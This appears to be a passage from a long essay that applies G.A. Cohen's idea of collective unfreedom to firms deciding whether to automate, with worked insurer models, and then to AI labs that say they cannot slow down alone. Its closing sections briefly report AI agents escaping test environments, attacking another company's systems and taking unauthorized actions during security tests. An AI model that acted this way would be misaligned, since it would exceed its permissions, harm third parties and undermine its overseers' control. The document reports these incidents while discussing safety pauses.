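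### Who is forced when a company is

The philosophers Hillel Steiner and Jan Narveson suggested to Cohen that his reasoning implies capitalists are unfree too. Marx's law of competition seems to support them, since it leaves each capitalist to choose between keeping up and being ruined. Cohen replied that a capitalist can also stop being one, by selling up or giving his wealth away. "The capitalist qua capitalist" may have to keep up with competitors, but Cohen objected that the capitalist qua capitalist is not a human being. The phrase describes a role that the person occupying it can leave.

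Cohen also denied that capitalists are collectively unfree to leave their class. They couldn't all sell their assets at once, because someone would have to buy them, but they could all give their wealth away. Nothing in the structure of capitalism stops the whole capitalist class from ceasing to exist, whereas workers have a limited number of exits from theirs.

His reply doesn't transfer directly to a company. A person who stops being a capitalist still has a life to lead, but an insurance company that stops selling insurance may have nothing else to do. If it would close unless it automated, it has no acceptable alternative by its own standards. But a company doesn't suffer when it closes, so whether closure would be particularly bad depends on how it would affect individual people.

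Cohen's reply works well for most shareholders. Someone with a varied portfolio can sell the shares, accept a lower return or write off the loss. It works less well for a family whose savings and home are tied up in the business, because a buyer may offer very little for a firm that is losing to its competitors.

In *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues analysed a December 2025 survey of about 6,000 firms in 12 countries. Firms listed on a stock exchange or backed by venture capital were among the most advanced users of AI, while firms owned by a family or one person more often used it infrequently or not at all. The researchers suggest that listed firms may plan to invest more in AI partly because shareholders press them to modernise, though they also mention easier access to finance. If shareholders are part of the explanation, some of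 the pressure on a listed firm comes from people who could ease it without serious loss.

Managers are in a different position from owners. A chief executive who refuses to automate might lose her job, but that is rarely a disaster for someone with savings and good prospects, so she is usually free to refuse to dismiss the assessors herself. She may not be free to keep them in their jobs, though, because the board can replace her with someone who will dismiss them. If she does dismiss them, she can probably say truthfully that it was going to happen anyway, but not that she had to do it.

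Closure is often worst for the staff, who usually don't make the decision. Suppose an insurer employs 400 people, including 60 claims assessors. Automating claims would eliminate the assessors' jobs, while bankruptcy would eliminate all 400. The managers might reasonably automate to protect the other 340 jobs, but they would be citing a hardship that falls mainly on the staff. That hardship could help justify the decision without showing that the managers or the shareholders were forced to make it.

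The public's stake depends on what the organisation does. If an insurer fails, its customers can usually buy a policy elsewhere, although they may lose the chance of having a person decide their claims. But the managers of a town's only hospital couldn't escape the pressure to automate by closing it, because its patients can't easily go elsewhere. Cohen's suggestion that the owner could leave is least useful for the hospital, because leaving would seriously harm people who had no part in the decision.

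### How firms without AI have fared

A firm that refuses to automate would have to close only if firms that use AI had a large enough advantage over those that don't. In most studies from 2025 and 2026, the average advantage was small or undetectable.

One of the larger estimates comes from *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper covering more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. Firms that adopt AI may have been more productive to begin with, so the researchers used the adoption rates of similar American firms to isolate the part of each European firm's adoption that didn't depend on its own performance. They found that adoption raised output per worker by 4%. The gain came from more capital per worker, without job losses, and was concentrated in medium and large firms.

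A 4% advantage is much smaller than the doubling in Marx's example. Suppose wages are 30% of an insurer's revenue. If its rivals' staff produce 4% more for the same pay, the rivals save about 1.2% of revenue, before paying for the additional equipment and software. An insurer with a 5% profit margin could match a price cut of that size and remain profitable, but one with a 1% margin could not.

Other studies found smaller effects. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three. Ferrando and colleagues found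 no statistically significant difference in productivity, on average, between firms that used AI and those that didn't. In information technology and research, however, firms that used AI were more likely to report productivity gains.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that among large American companies, too, heavier users of AI did not consistently have higher revenue per employee between 2016 and 2025. That comparison could understate the benefits if firms with less productive staff were more eager to adopt AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes the short-run effects on productivity and wages as negligible even where firms invest.

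Firms that buy AI may also gain less than firms that develop it. In *From the firm- to the application-level*, Castellacci (2026) reviewed 44 studies and reports that AI's effects on productivity are positive on average but still limited. In one of them, a French study, firms that had developed their own AI still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for differences in which firms adopt it, but firms that had bought AI did not. A plausible reason is that competitors can buy the same product.

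Marx's argument also requires prices to fall, and there is no sign in the European survey that firms expect them to. Firms that used AI significantly expected to raise their selling prices over the next year by about 0.85 percentage points more than non-users did. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that these firms may be passing on the cost of AI or charging for better quality. Either way, a firm without AI is under less pressure if its competitors are raising their prices.

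This evidence is weaker than it looks as a guide to what would happen to a firm that refused. About 70% of the European firms used AI, but only 7% described their use as significant, so most comparisons are between firms that use a little and firms that use none. Such comparisons reveal little about an insurer that keeps its assessors after its competitors have automated the whole job. Many non-users also aren't refusing AI, and the barrier that non-users and light users mentioned most often was a lack of AI skills. A survey of firms still operating leaves out any that have closed. AI systems have also improved considerably since these surveys, so the advantage could now be larger.

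The pressure to automate is probably also very uneven. By June 2025, 2% of Italian construction firms with fewer than 50 employees had invested in AI, compared with 73% of Austrian service firms with 50 or more. A small Italian builder therefore had few similar competitors whose use of AI could have forced it to follow.

Firms that don't adopt a technology can fall seriously behind those that do, as happened with industrial robots. In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo studied 55,390 French manufacturers, of which 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters increased their employment, but they grew at the expense of their competitors, and total employment in their industries fell. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka found a similar division among Spanish manufacturers in *Robots and Firms* (2021). Output at firms that adopted robots rose by 20% to 25% within four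 years, while firms that didn't adopt them lost many jobs. Production-line robots are too different from software that assesses claims for the size of these effects to carry over. But the two studies make it hard to argue that today's small average differences won't grow.

### Responding to rivals

Firms may adopt AI because they expect their competitors to, even before it affects their profits. Castellacci says firms buy standard customer-facing AI defensively. A retailer might subscribe to the same recommendation service as its competitors, which gives it no advantage but may keep it from falling behind.

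Two experiments tested how much competitors' behaviour matters. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, asked 3,300 firms in 12 EU countries how many similar firms had invested in AI, then gave half of them the correct figures. Most had guessed too low, and on average firms underestimated the share in their own country by 18 percentage points. Ferrando and colleagues report that firms that learned the true figures raised their forecasts of how many competitors would invest in future by 4.3 points. These firms also planned to devote almost 2 percentage points more of their own investment to AI, a substantial change given that the average firm planned to devote 9%.

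The Italian results were less clear. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, ran a similar experiment in a Bank of Italy survey of about 3,000 firms, covering both AI and robots. When firms expected the share of competitors adopting advanced technologies to be one percentage point higher, their own planned robot adoption rose by 0.735 points. The researchers found no significant effect on planned AI adoption, though they couldn't rule out a modest one.

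These experiments show that firms sometimes follow their competitors, but not that they are forced to. The researchers changed what the firms believed and not the market itself, so a firm that had no acceptable alternative after reading the figures had none before. In Cohen's locked room, a person who wrongly believes that the others would snatch the key is still free to pick it up. Likewise, a firm that overestimates the danger of refusing may automate when it didn't have to. When the European firms were wrong, they usually underestimated that danger, so some may have been under more pressure than they realised.

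### Customers who want a person

A few companies have automated work and then partly reversed the decision. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said too much emphasis on cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. In the same year, Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew 45 planned job cuts that it had linked to a new voice bot, after a union challenged them.

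The two companies' reversals show that a firm sometimes has choices other than automating a job or keeping people in it, and that it can find it has cut too many jobs. Anyone who called those particular cuts unavoidable would have been wrong. However, neither company showed that a firm could do without AI.

Whether firms can survive by offering human service depends on how many customers want it and what they will pay. In 2024 the research company Gartner published a survey of 5,728 customers, in which 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service, and 53% said they would consider switching to a competitor if they learned that a company was going to use it. These answers probably overstate the market for human service, because the respondents didn't have to pay for their preference. Some would presumably change their minds if the policy with a human assessor cost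 £80 more.

Even a fairly large group of customers willing to pay more for human assessors may support only a few firms. Suppose a country's insurers sell 10 million policies, 5% of customers would pay enough extra for human assessors, and an insurer needs 100,000 policies to cover its costs. Those customers would buy 500,000 policies, enough for five insurers. If 20% would pay, there would be enough for 20. But if the insurers that keep assessors have to charge more because each one is small, some of those customers will leave, and fewer such insurers will be able to cover their costs.

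Even if a market has room for five insurers, a fourth may not find a place in it. If three insurers already serve 450,000 of the 500,000 policies, a fourth can't reach the 100,000 it needs without taking customers from them. It might then be forced to automate even though the other three are not.

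## Refusing alone and refusing together

An insurer may be unable to keep its human assessors because too many rivals have kept theirs (crowding) or because too few have (isolation). Cohen's locked room is a case of crowding, but much of the worry about competitive automation concerns isolation.

### Four patterns

Whether one firm could refuse automation while its rivals automate is a separate question from whether all of them could refuse at once. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a firm can refuse if it would still cover its costs.

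| Could one firm refuse alone? | Could all refuse together? | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Open door | Software saves so little that any insurer can keep its assessors and stay profitable |
| Yes | No | Locked room | The country has enough trained assessors for a few insurers but not for all |
| No | Yes | Race | An insurer that keeps its assessors alone loses money, but all of them could keep theirs at once |
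| No | No | Closed door | Customers won't pay what human assessors cost, whatever the insurers do |

Cohen's definition of collective unfreedom covers the locked room and the closed door, but not the race. Firms in a race are free to refuse automation together but not alone, which is the reverse of Cohen's case.

The reversal can't happen in Cohen's room. If all ten people could walk out together, each could walk out alone, because leaving doesn't get harder when others stay. But refusing automation can get harder for a firm when other firms don't refuse, so a race is more like a room whose door is so heavy that it takes all ten people to push it open.

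### Ten insurers and two places

A market with few customers for human work looks like a locked room, and we can test whether it is one with an invented example. Ten insurers sell a million policies in a country where everyone has to buy one. An insurer with human assessors needs 100,000 policies to cover its costs, while an automated insurer needs fewer. As long as cheaper automated policies are on sale, only 200,000 customers will pay extra for a human assessor. Automated insurers can take on as many customers as apply.

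| Insurers that refuse | Policies each of them sells | Do they cover their costs? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | Yes |
| 2 | 100,000 | Just |
| 3 | About 66,700 | No |
| 6 | About 33,300 | No |
| 9 | About 22,200 | No |
| 10 | 100,000 | Just |

Up to the ninth insurer, this market resembles the room with two exits. But in the last row, where all ten refuse, nobody sells automated policies, so the 800,000 customers who wanted the cheaper product have to buy from an insurer with assessors. All ten can therefore refuse, and by Cohen's definition they are not collectively unfree.

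The resemblance fails because the two limits have different causes. The jailer's door lets only one person out of the room, whatever the ten do. In the market, the insurers that don't refuse automation limit how many others can, so the limit would disappear if every insurer refused.

The ten insurers would still struggle to switch one at a time. A third refuser would leave all three short of customers, including the two that had been doing well. If one insurer switched each month, the first three would lose money for seven months, until the tenth joined them. Without large reserves, all ten would have to switch on the same date. So in a market with places for two refusers, a third insurer faces a different problem from the people in the room. It needs seven willing partners, much as Tim the ice dancer needs the rest of his formation.

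This result depends heavily on automated insurers being able to grow. Suppose each could handle only 100,000 policies. If three insurers refused, the other seven could serve 700,000 customers, and the remaining 300,000 would have to buy from the three, which is just enough. The same is true for any larger number of refusers. Insurers cannot get past the middle of the table because software lets one automated insurer serve customers who would otherwise have needed several.

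### Who counts as part of the group

Suppose the original ten insurers have all refused, and then an eleventh opens with no assessors and sells cheap policies to the 800,000 customers who prefer them. The ten are left with 200,000 customers, enough for two of them. They can no longer all refuse, and Cohen's ratio is 2/10, just as it is for ten people with two exits. Even if no such company exists yet, the ten couldn't keep their assessors for long if anyone could profitably set one up within a few months.

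A foreign insurer selling online would have the same effect. But if the foreign insurer refused as well, all eleven could keep their assessors, assuming there were enough customers for one more. The eleven could then refuse together even though the ten alone could not. This never happens in Cohen's room, where a group that can't all leave still can't after more people join it.

Drawing the boundary around fewer firms can also create collective unfreedom. If we consider only nine of the original ten insurers and assume the tenth will automate, no more than two of the nine can refuse, and whichever two do, the other seven can't. The nine then satisfy both parts of Cohen's condition for sharing in a collective unfreedom, although the ten do not. Anyone who says an industry is collectively unfree to refuse should therefore explain why the firms outside the boundary are fixed obstacles rather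 than possible partners. This is easier to explain for a company that doesn't exist yet than for an existing competitor.

A newcomer is a threat only if a firm of machines can beat a firm of people. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model an economy in which people and AI agents form competing firms and newcomers enter whenever they would profit. In their example, a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. They measure competence by the harmonic mean, an average that penalises weak spots. Either worker alone therefore scores 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of each scores 5. An AI that scored 3 at both tasks would be more competent than either worker but less competent than the team.

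Human firms in the model can't grow indefinitely, because the cost of coordinating more people eventually exceeds the gain from dividing work among them. AI agents may not face that limit. Imas and colleagues find that human employment changes gradually when AI replaces workers inside mixed firms, but can change suddenly when AI firms outcompete human ones. They present these as scenarios, not forecasts, and judge that current AI models are still fairly poor at coordinating. The ten insurers could together stop the gradual replacement, since they carry it out themselves, but an agreement among them couldn't stop a new AI firm from competing with them.

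The insurers can also be collectively unfree without any newcomer, if customers need something that only automation can supply. Suppose the country has enough trained assessors for 600,000 policies. Any one insurer could hire the staff it needs, but only six could do so at once, and the remaining 400,000 customers would have to accept software or go without cover. This is a locked room in Cohen's sense, though perhaps only a temporary one, because the industry could train more assessors in a few years.

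### Who pays for a layoff

The best-developed account of a race to automate is *The AI Layoff Trap*, by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas. It concerns an industry of *N* identical firms, each with *L* tasks that either a worker or AI can do. Layoffs at other firms harm a firm that refuses to automate, because people who lose their jobs spend less. The harm doesn't come from a lack of customers who want human work.

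Suppose a worker costs *w* per task and AI costs *c*, so a firm saves *s* = *w* − *c* on each task it automates. The displaced worker recovers a share *η* of the lost pay, for example through a new job. Workers spend a share *λ* of their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore reduces spending on those products by *ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*. A firm that automates a share *α* of its tasks earns:

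profit = *Π₀* + *L*(*sα* − *ℓᾱ* − ½*kα*²)

Here *ᾱ* is the average share automated across all firms, and *k* measures how quickly automation gets harder as a firm does more of it. *Π₀* is the profit each firm makes if no firm automates. It equals *A*/*N* + (*λ* − 1)*wL*, where *A* is spending that doesn't depend on the industry's wages.

Every firm sells the same amount at the same price, so each receives an equal share of total spending. A firm that automates one more task keeps the whole saving, *s*, but bears only *ℓ*/*N* of the lost spending, and its rivals bear the rest. The firm gains from automating further as long as *s* is greater than *ℓ*/*N* + *kα*. This comparison doesn't depend on what rivals do, so automating up to this point is a dominant strategy, meaning the most profitable choice whatever the others do. That remains true even if every firm knows that all of them will end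 up worse off.

Each firm automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, while the share that would maximise the firms' combined profit is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*, provided both shares lie between 0 and 1. The gap, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, grows with the number of firms and disappears for a monopolist, who bears the whole loss. For example, if *w* = 1, *c* = 0.3, *λ* = 0.5, *η* = 0.3 and *k* = 1, ten firms would each automate 66.5% of their tasks, although automating 35% would maximise their combined profit.

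### A worked race

The conflict is sharpest when every task is equally easy to automate, so that *k* is zero and a firm does best by automating either everything or nothing. Take ten firms with one unit of work each, a wage of 1 and an AI cost of 0.7. Workers again spend half their income on the industry's products and recover 30% of lost pay. A firm that automates saves 0.3 and reduces the industry's sales by 0.35, but its own share of that loss is only 0.035.

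| Rivals that automate | Change in profit if the firm refuses | Change in profit if the firm automates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.265 |
| 3 | −0.105 | +0.160 |
| 6 | −0.210 | +0.055 |
| 9 | −0.315 | −0.050 |

All the changes are relative to a market in which no firm automates. In every row, automating earns the firm 0.265 more than refusing. The firms face a prisoner's dilemma, because if all ten automate, each earns 0.05 less than if none had.

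It is also a race, in the sense that no firm can afford to refuse alone, only if the firms' baseline profit is low enough. If the baseline is 0.4, a lone refuser still makes 0.085, which is much less than the 0.35 it would have made by automating but enough to stay in business. If the baseline is 0.2, a lone refuser loses 0.115. The incentive to automate is the same in both industries, so showing that automating is a dominant strategy is not enough to show that a firm was forced to do it.

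The same sums show how many firms have to refuse before refusing becomes affordable.

| Baseline profit | Profit of a lone refuser | Fewest firms that can refuse without a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.085 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −0.015 | 2 |
| 0.2 | −0.115 | 5 |
| 0.1 | −0.215 | 8 |

With a baseline of 0.2, five firms can keep their workers while the other five automate, and each firm that keeps its workers still makes 0.025. Half the firms in that industry would be enough, so the claim "we could only do it if everyone did" would be false there.

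Each additional refuser here makes refusing easier for the others, because it preserves 0.035 of sales for every firm. In the market with two places for human insurers, a third refuser made things worse for the first two. The effect of one more refusal on the firms that have already refused is therefore a practical way to tell a race, where it helps them, from a locked room, where it hurts them.

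The firms in the model are identical, and dropping that assumption can change which firms can refuse. Suppose five of the ten start with a profit of 0.4 and five with 0.2. Each stronger firm can refuse alone. If all five do, a weaker firm that joins them faces at most four automated rivals and makes at least 0.06. The stronger firms could therefore make refusal possible for weaker firms that couldn't refuse alone, which an industry-wide average would not show.

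### Why the firms can't just agree

If all ten firms would be better off refusing automation, they have an obvious reason to agree to refuse. Falk and Tsoukalas give four reasons why such an agreement wouldn't hold. A firm that breaks the agreement gains even if everyone else keeps it, so a promise without enforcement changes nothing. The harm is widely spread. In the worked example, one firm's automation costs each rival only 0.035, which is hardly worth a negotiation. Firms can't easily observe or verify how much work a rival has handed to AI. And automation is costly to undo, so punishing a firm that cheats won't bring back the jobs it has cut.

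The third reason is weaker than the others. When Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, publicly attributed the layoffs to AI. Rivals may not know which tasks a company has automated, but they would almost certainly notice a layoff of that size. Smaller changes, such as letting software settle claims that an assessor used to check, would be much harder to detect.

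A smaller group could agree to refuse without the rest, but its members would do better than under full automation only if the group included nearly the whole industry. If nine of the ten firms refuse and the last one automates, each of the nine ends up 0.035 below the baseline, which is better than the 0.05 each would lose if all ten automated. If only eight refuse, each loses 0.07, so the eight would do better to automate too. Even the group of nine is fragile, because the firm outside it earns 0.265 above the baseline and every member would rather be in that firm's position.

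With a baseline profit of 0.2, firms can afford to refuse if five do so together, but they gain from refusing only if nine do. Firms that say they are waiting for enough others to join may have either number in mind.

A new firm can also start the race to automate. Suppose AI costs 0.9 instead of 0.7, so automating saves only 0.1. With three firms in the industry, each would lose about 0.117 in sales through its own layoffs, so none automates. With four, each would lose only 0.0875, so all of them automate. The fourth firm causes this by diluting each firm's share of the damage, even if it has the same technology and scruples as the others. Falk and Tsoukalas show that the prospect of everyone automating can keep a newcomer out, because the remaining profits wouldn't repay the cost of entering.

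In the model, a firm can also be tempted to automate without being forced to. A universal basic income raises *A*, the spending that doesn't depend on the industry's wages. If it raised *A* from 7 to 9 in the worked example, the baseline profit would go from 0.2 to 0.4, and a lone refuser would no longer lose money, though it would still earn 0.265 more by automating. A tax of more than 0.265 on each automated task would remove that temptation. Of the six remedies Falk and Tsoukalas examine, only a tax on automation fully corrects the incentive in their model.

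### A promise that firms would want to keep

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) describes a local market in which the race to automate is not a prisoner's dilemma, because firms do best by copying the majority. Banerjee and Wang assume that a firm with a human team earns more from each additional customer, for instance because people check or tailor the work. But the firm has to pay the team even when business is slow, whereas it would pay for AI only when using it.

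Wages also support local spending in this model. If most firms keep their teams, customers have enough money for a team to cover its cost. If most firms automate, the market shrinks until a team costs more than it brings in. Both outcomes are stable, and which one a town ends up with can depend on what its firms expect of each other, since a firm may automate simply because it thinks the others are about to.

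In one illustration, automating would displace 37.5% of a firm's team. Keeping the team is then more profitable than automating only if more than about 52% of firms do the same. In an industry of ten firms, roughly six would have to keep their teams for that to remain the more profitable choice.

This affects what an agreement can achieve. In Falk and Tsoukalas's industry, a firm that promises to refuse if the others do has a reason to break its promise once they have refused. In Banerjee and Wang's market, the firm has a reason to keep its promise, so firms there need confidence in one another more than they need enforcement.

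It is unclear how often markets are like this. With the same figures, both outcomes are possible only when automation displaces between about 36% and 39% of the team. Whatever other firms do, each firm keeps its team below that range and automates above it. The range narrows further if wages fall as firms automate. Banerjee and Wang use these figures to illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate them for a real town. A firm with a human team could also earn less than an automated rival without losing money, so their model leaves open whether anyone is forced to automate.

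### How much demand would really disappear

In the worked example, the dilemma exists only if AI costs between 0.65 and 0.965 of a worker's wage, which is a fairly narrow range. Within it, automating saves a firm more than the 0.035 that it costs the firm, but less than the 0.35 that it costs the industry. If AI costs 0.6, each firm gains 0.05 when they all automate. The workers still lose, but the owners no longer have a financial reason to refuse together. Cheaper AI would increase the pressure on a lone firm to automate and weaken the case for an agreement.

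How much income displaced workers recover is just as important. If they recovered 45% of their lost pay instead of 30%, the industry would lose 0.275 in sales for each unit of work automated, and automating everything would leave each firm 0.025 better off. Firms could still refuse together, but they would earn less by doing so.

The assumption that half of workers' income goes back to the industry that employed them also fits few single industries. Insurance assessors spend only a small part of their pay on insurance. If they spent 2%, automating their work would cost insurers 0.014 in sales and save them 0.3. The assumption makes more sense for a whole economy, where one firm's staff are another firm's customers. Falk and Tsoukalas note that counting only one industry understates the total damage, since displaced workers cut their spending everywhere. That is a good point, but it makes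 an agreement harder to imagine, because the firms with a shared interest in refusing would be thousands of companies with little else in common instead of ten insurers.

Owners' spending might replace some of the lost sales, but it couldn't replace all of them in the worked example. The owners save 0.3 on each unit of work and the industry loses 0.35, so there would be a shortfall even if they spent everything they saved on the industry's products.

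Governments and central banks can also replace lost demand. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, start from a similar problem: automation moves income from workers, who spend most of it, to owners, who save more. Without a policy response, this can cause a slump in which firms sell less despite being more productive. If the central bank keeps everyone employed, the same technology produces a boom, and workers eventually consume more because output grows by more than their share of it shrinks. The central bank may not manage this, because protecting jobs may require accepting higher inflation early on, and later it may be unable to cut interest rates any further.

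Output is fixed in Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model, so a firm that automates never expands. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) models firms that use cheap AI to grow and that hire some people as they do. The extra unemployment then depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices, ranging from 7.2 percentage points when they respond weakly to almost none when they respond strongly.

These objections suggest the harm from lost demand could be smaller than in the worked example. But the basic model also leaves out the pressure Marx described. In that model, a firm that keeps its workers sells as much as its rivals at the same price, so nobody undercuts it or takes its customers, and it suffers only because total spending has fallen.

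Falk and Tsoukalas add competition for customers in an extension where AI produces more per task than a worker does. Under this extension, when nine firms automate in the industry with a baseline profit of 0.4, total spending falls from 14 to 10.85, and the firms divide it in proportion to how much each produces. If AI produces no more than a worker, the lone refuser makes 0.085. If AI produces 4% more, the productivity gain that the Bank for International Settlements paper estimated for European firms, the refuser makes about 0.047. At 10% more, it makes a small loss. A fairly modest productivity advantage can therefore prevent any firm from refusing alone in an industry where each otherwise could, even though all ten could still refuse together.

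### From lost jobs to lost control

In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, *α* is both the share of tasks a firm automates and the share of its staff it lays off. Neither share measures human control. If every displaced worker quickly found a job with the same pay, *η* would be 1, *ℓ* would be zero, and the model would show no loss, even if software were making every decision in the industry.

For the model to explain lost control, the firm would have to be saving on people who can question and overrule the software, who may be only a small part of the payroll. We have some reason to expect firms to make this cut. Falk and Tsoukalas cite work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that as AI becomes more reliable, it becomes prohibitively expensive to give people enough incentive to oversee it properly. This is plausibly because careless checking is hard to spot when there are few mistakes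 to catch. A reviewer who approves everything will soon be found out if the software gets one claim in 20 wrong, but perhaps not for years if it gets one in 10,000 wrong.

The account also needs a harm that spreads to other firms. The loss of workers' spending is one such harm, but the same dilemma can arise without it. Suppose each of ten insurers would save 0.05 by dismissing the people who review its software's decisions. Each insurer that does this makes more errors, which damage trust in insurers generally and cost the industry 0.08 in sales, shared equally. An insurer that dismisses its reviewers bears only 0.008 of the loss it causes, so it gains 0.042 by dismissing them, whatever the others do. If all ten dismiss their reviewers, each is 0.03 worse off than if none had.

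The race to give up control depends on customers being unable to tell the insurers apart. If they knew which insurer had made the errors, an insurer that dropped its reviewers would lose the whole 0.08 to save 0.05, so it would keep them without any agreement. To establish such a race, someone has to show that a large part of the damage would fall on competitors, not only that the damage would be large.

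Alternatively, the harm might fall only on claimants. If the software wrongly rejects a claim, the claimant may never learn why and may have no better insurer to switch to. The ten insurers would then lose nothing by dismissing their reviewers, and each would save 0.05. They could all choose to keep human control, but they would face no dilemma and have no financial reason to do so.

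## AI companies that say they cannot slow down alone

The companies that build the most capable AI models are the best-documented case of firms that say they would hold back together but can't do it alone. They are automating their own research. Their models write much of the code for the next models, and each company has to decide how far to let this go before its staff can understand and correct the results. In this industry, refusing automation means slowing down enough for people to keep up, even if rivals do not slow down.

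In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone at once. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories were not yet asking any company to slow down.

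Being under pressure is different from being unable to slow down, but press coverage sometimes treated them as the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported a consensus that no single lab can afford to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a signatory who works at OpenAI, wrote instead that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally. Being unwilling to stop alone doesn't make an actor unfree to stop, just as a person who is unwilling to leave Cohen's room without the others is still free to leave it.

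A company that says it can't slow down alone may mean that it would fail, that it would lose its place at the front, or that slowing down would do no good because others would carry on. Anthropic has mostly argued the third. In an essay that Felstead (2026) discusses in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the company wrote in June that a unilateral pause would change who the front-runner is without giving society the wider deliberation it needs. This claim concerns group freedom, since Anthropic can slow its own research but not the whole frontier.

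### Amodei's plan and his rivals' replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states.

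Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Amodei wrote that the second requires industry-wide coordination and the third requires global coordination. So he accepted that Anthropic could do something alone, but he reserved large slowdowns for joint action. He thought companies could do this together without losing their commercial advantage or America's lead.

Dario Amodei's main rivals replied within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX includes the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that they needed to pace frontier AI development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. None of these replies committed a company to a particular delay. At an earlier staff meeting, Altman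 had raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

On 30 November both companies went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for a law with five elements, including a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Under their proposal, which VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, all the labs would share the limits, and each would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Altman and Brockman also praised competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, so they weren't asking for it to end.

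### What the companies did without an agreement

While their leaders were calling for joint action, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their work alone.

| When, in 2026 | Company | What it did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Anthropic | Paused some higher-risk training for several weeks | Unauthorised actions by its models during security tests |
| August | OpenAI | Paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that a coming model might be dangerously good at hacking |
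| September | OpenAI | Paused training of its most advanced models again and delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | An agent's escape from a test environment, and unauthorised behaviour by the new model |
| Announced in November | Anthropic | Delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks | Time to improve security and alignment, with no incident behind it |

The pauses were partial. Anthropic had resumed most of the affected training by the start of September (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). OpenAI kept ChatGPT and its other public services running during its September pause, according to the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). The company also said it might pause again as its models improved. When it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite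 meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

OpenAI was in a weak commercial position when it slowed down. Liu (2026) reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*) that OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's was more than $11.5 billion. OpenAI's operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion, and some of its investors were disappointed. The company also estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. With the same computing power, it could therefore do about a sixth less of that work than a rival that didn't monitor.

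A sceptic can explain the August pause without assuming that OpenAI was willing to sacrifice speed for safety. OpenAI had just lost control of its own agents, so carrying on would have been embarrassing and possibly expensive. Liu also describes online commentators who suspected the pause was marketing, or who wondered whether labs might start citing safety to explain disappointing training runs, since outsiders can't easily tell a safety concern from a poor result.

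Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence that a company can slow down alone, because it didn't follow an incident. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. The company therefore had new shareholders to answer to. But six weeks is short, and outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of when training would otherwise have started.

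The companies' one joint commitment doesn't limit their speed. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Amodei called it only "a start". These checks may make a later slowdown easier to verify, but a company could pass every audit without slowing down.

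### How much time a lead buys

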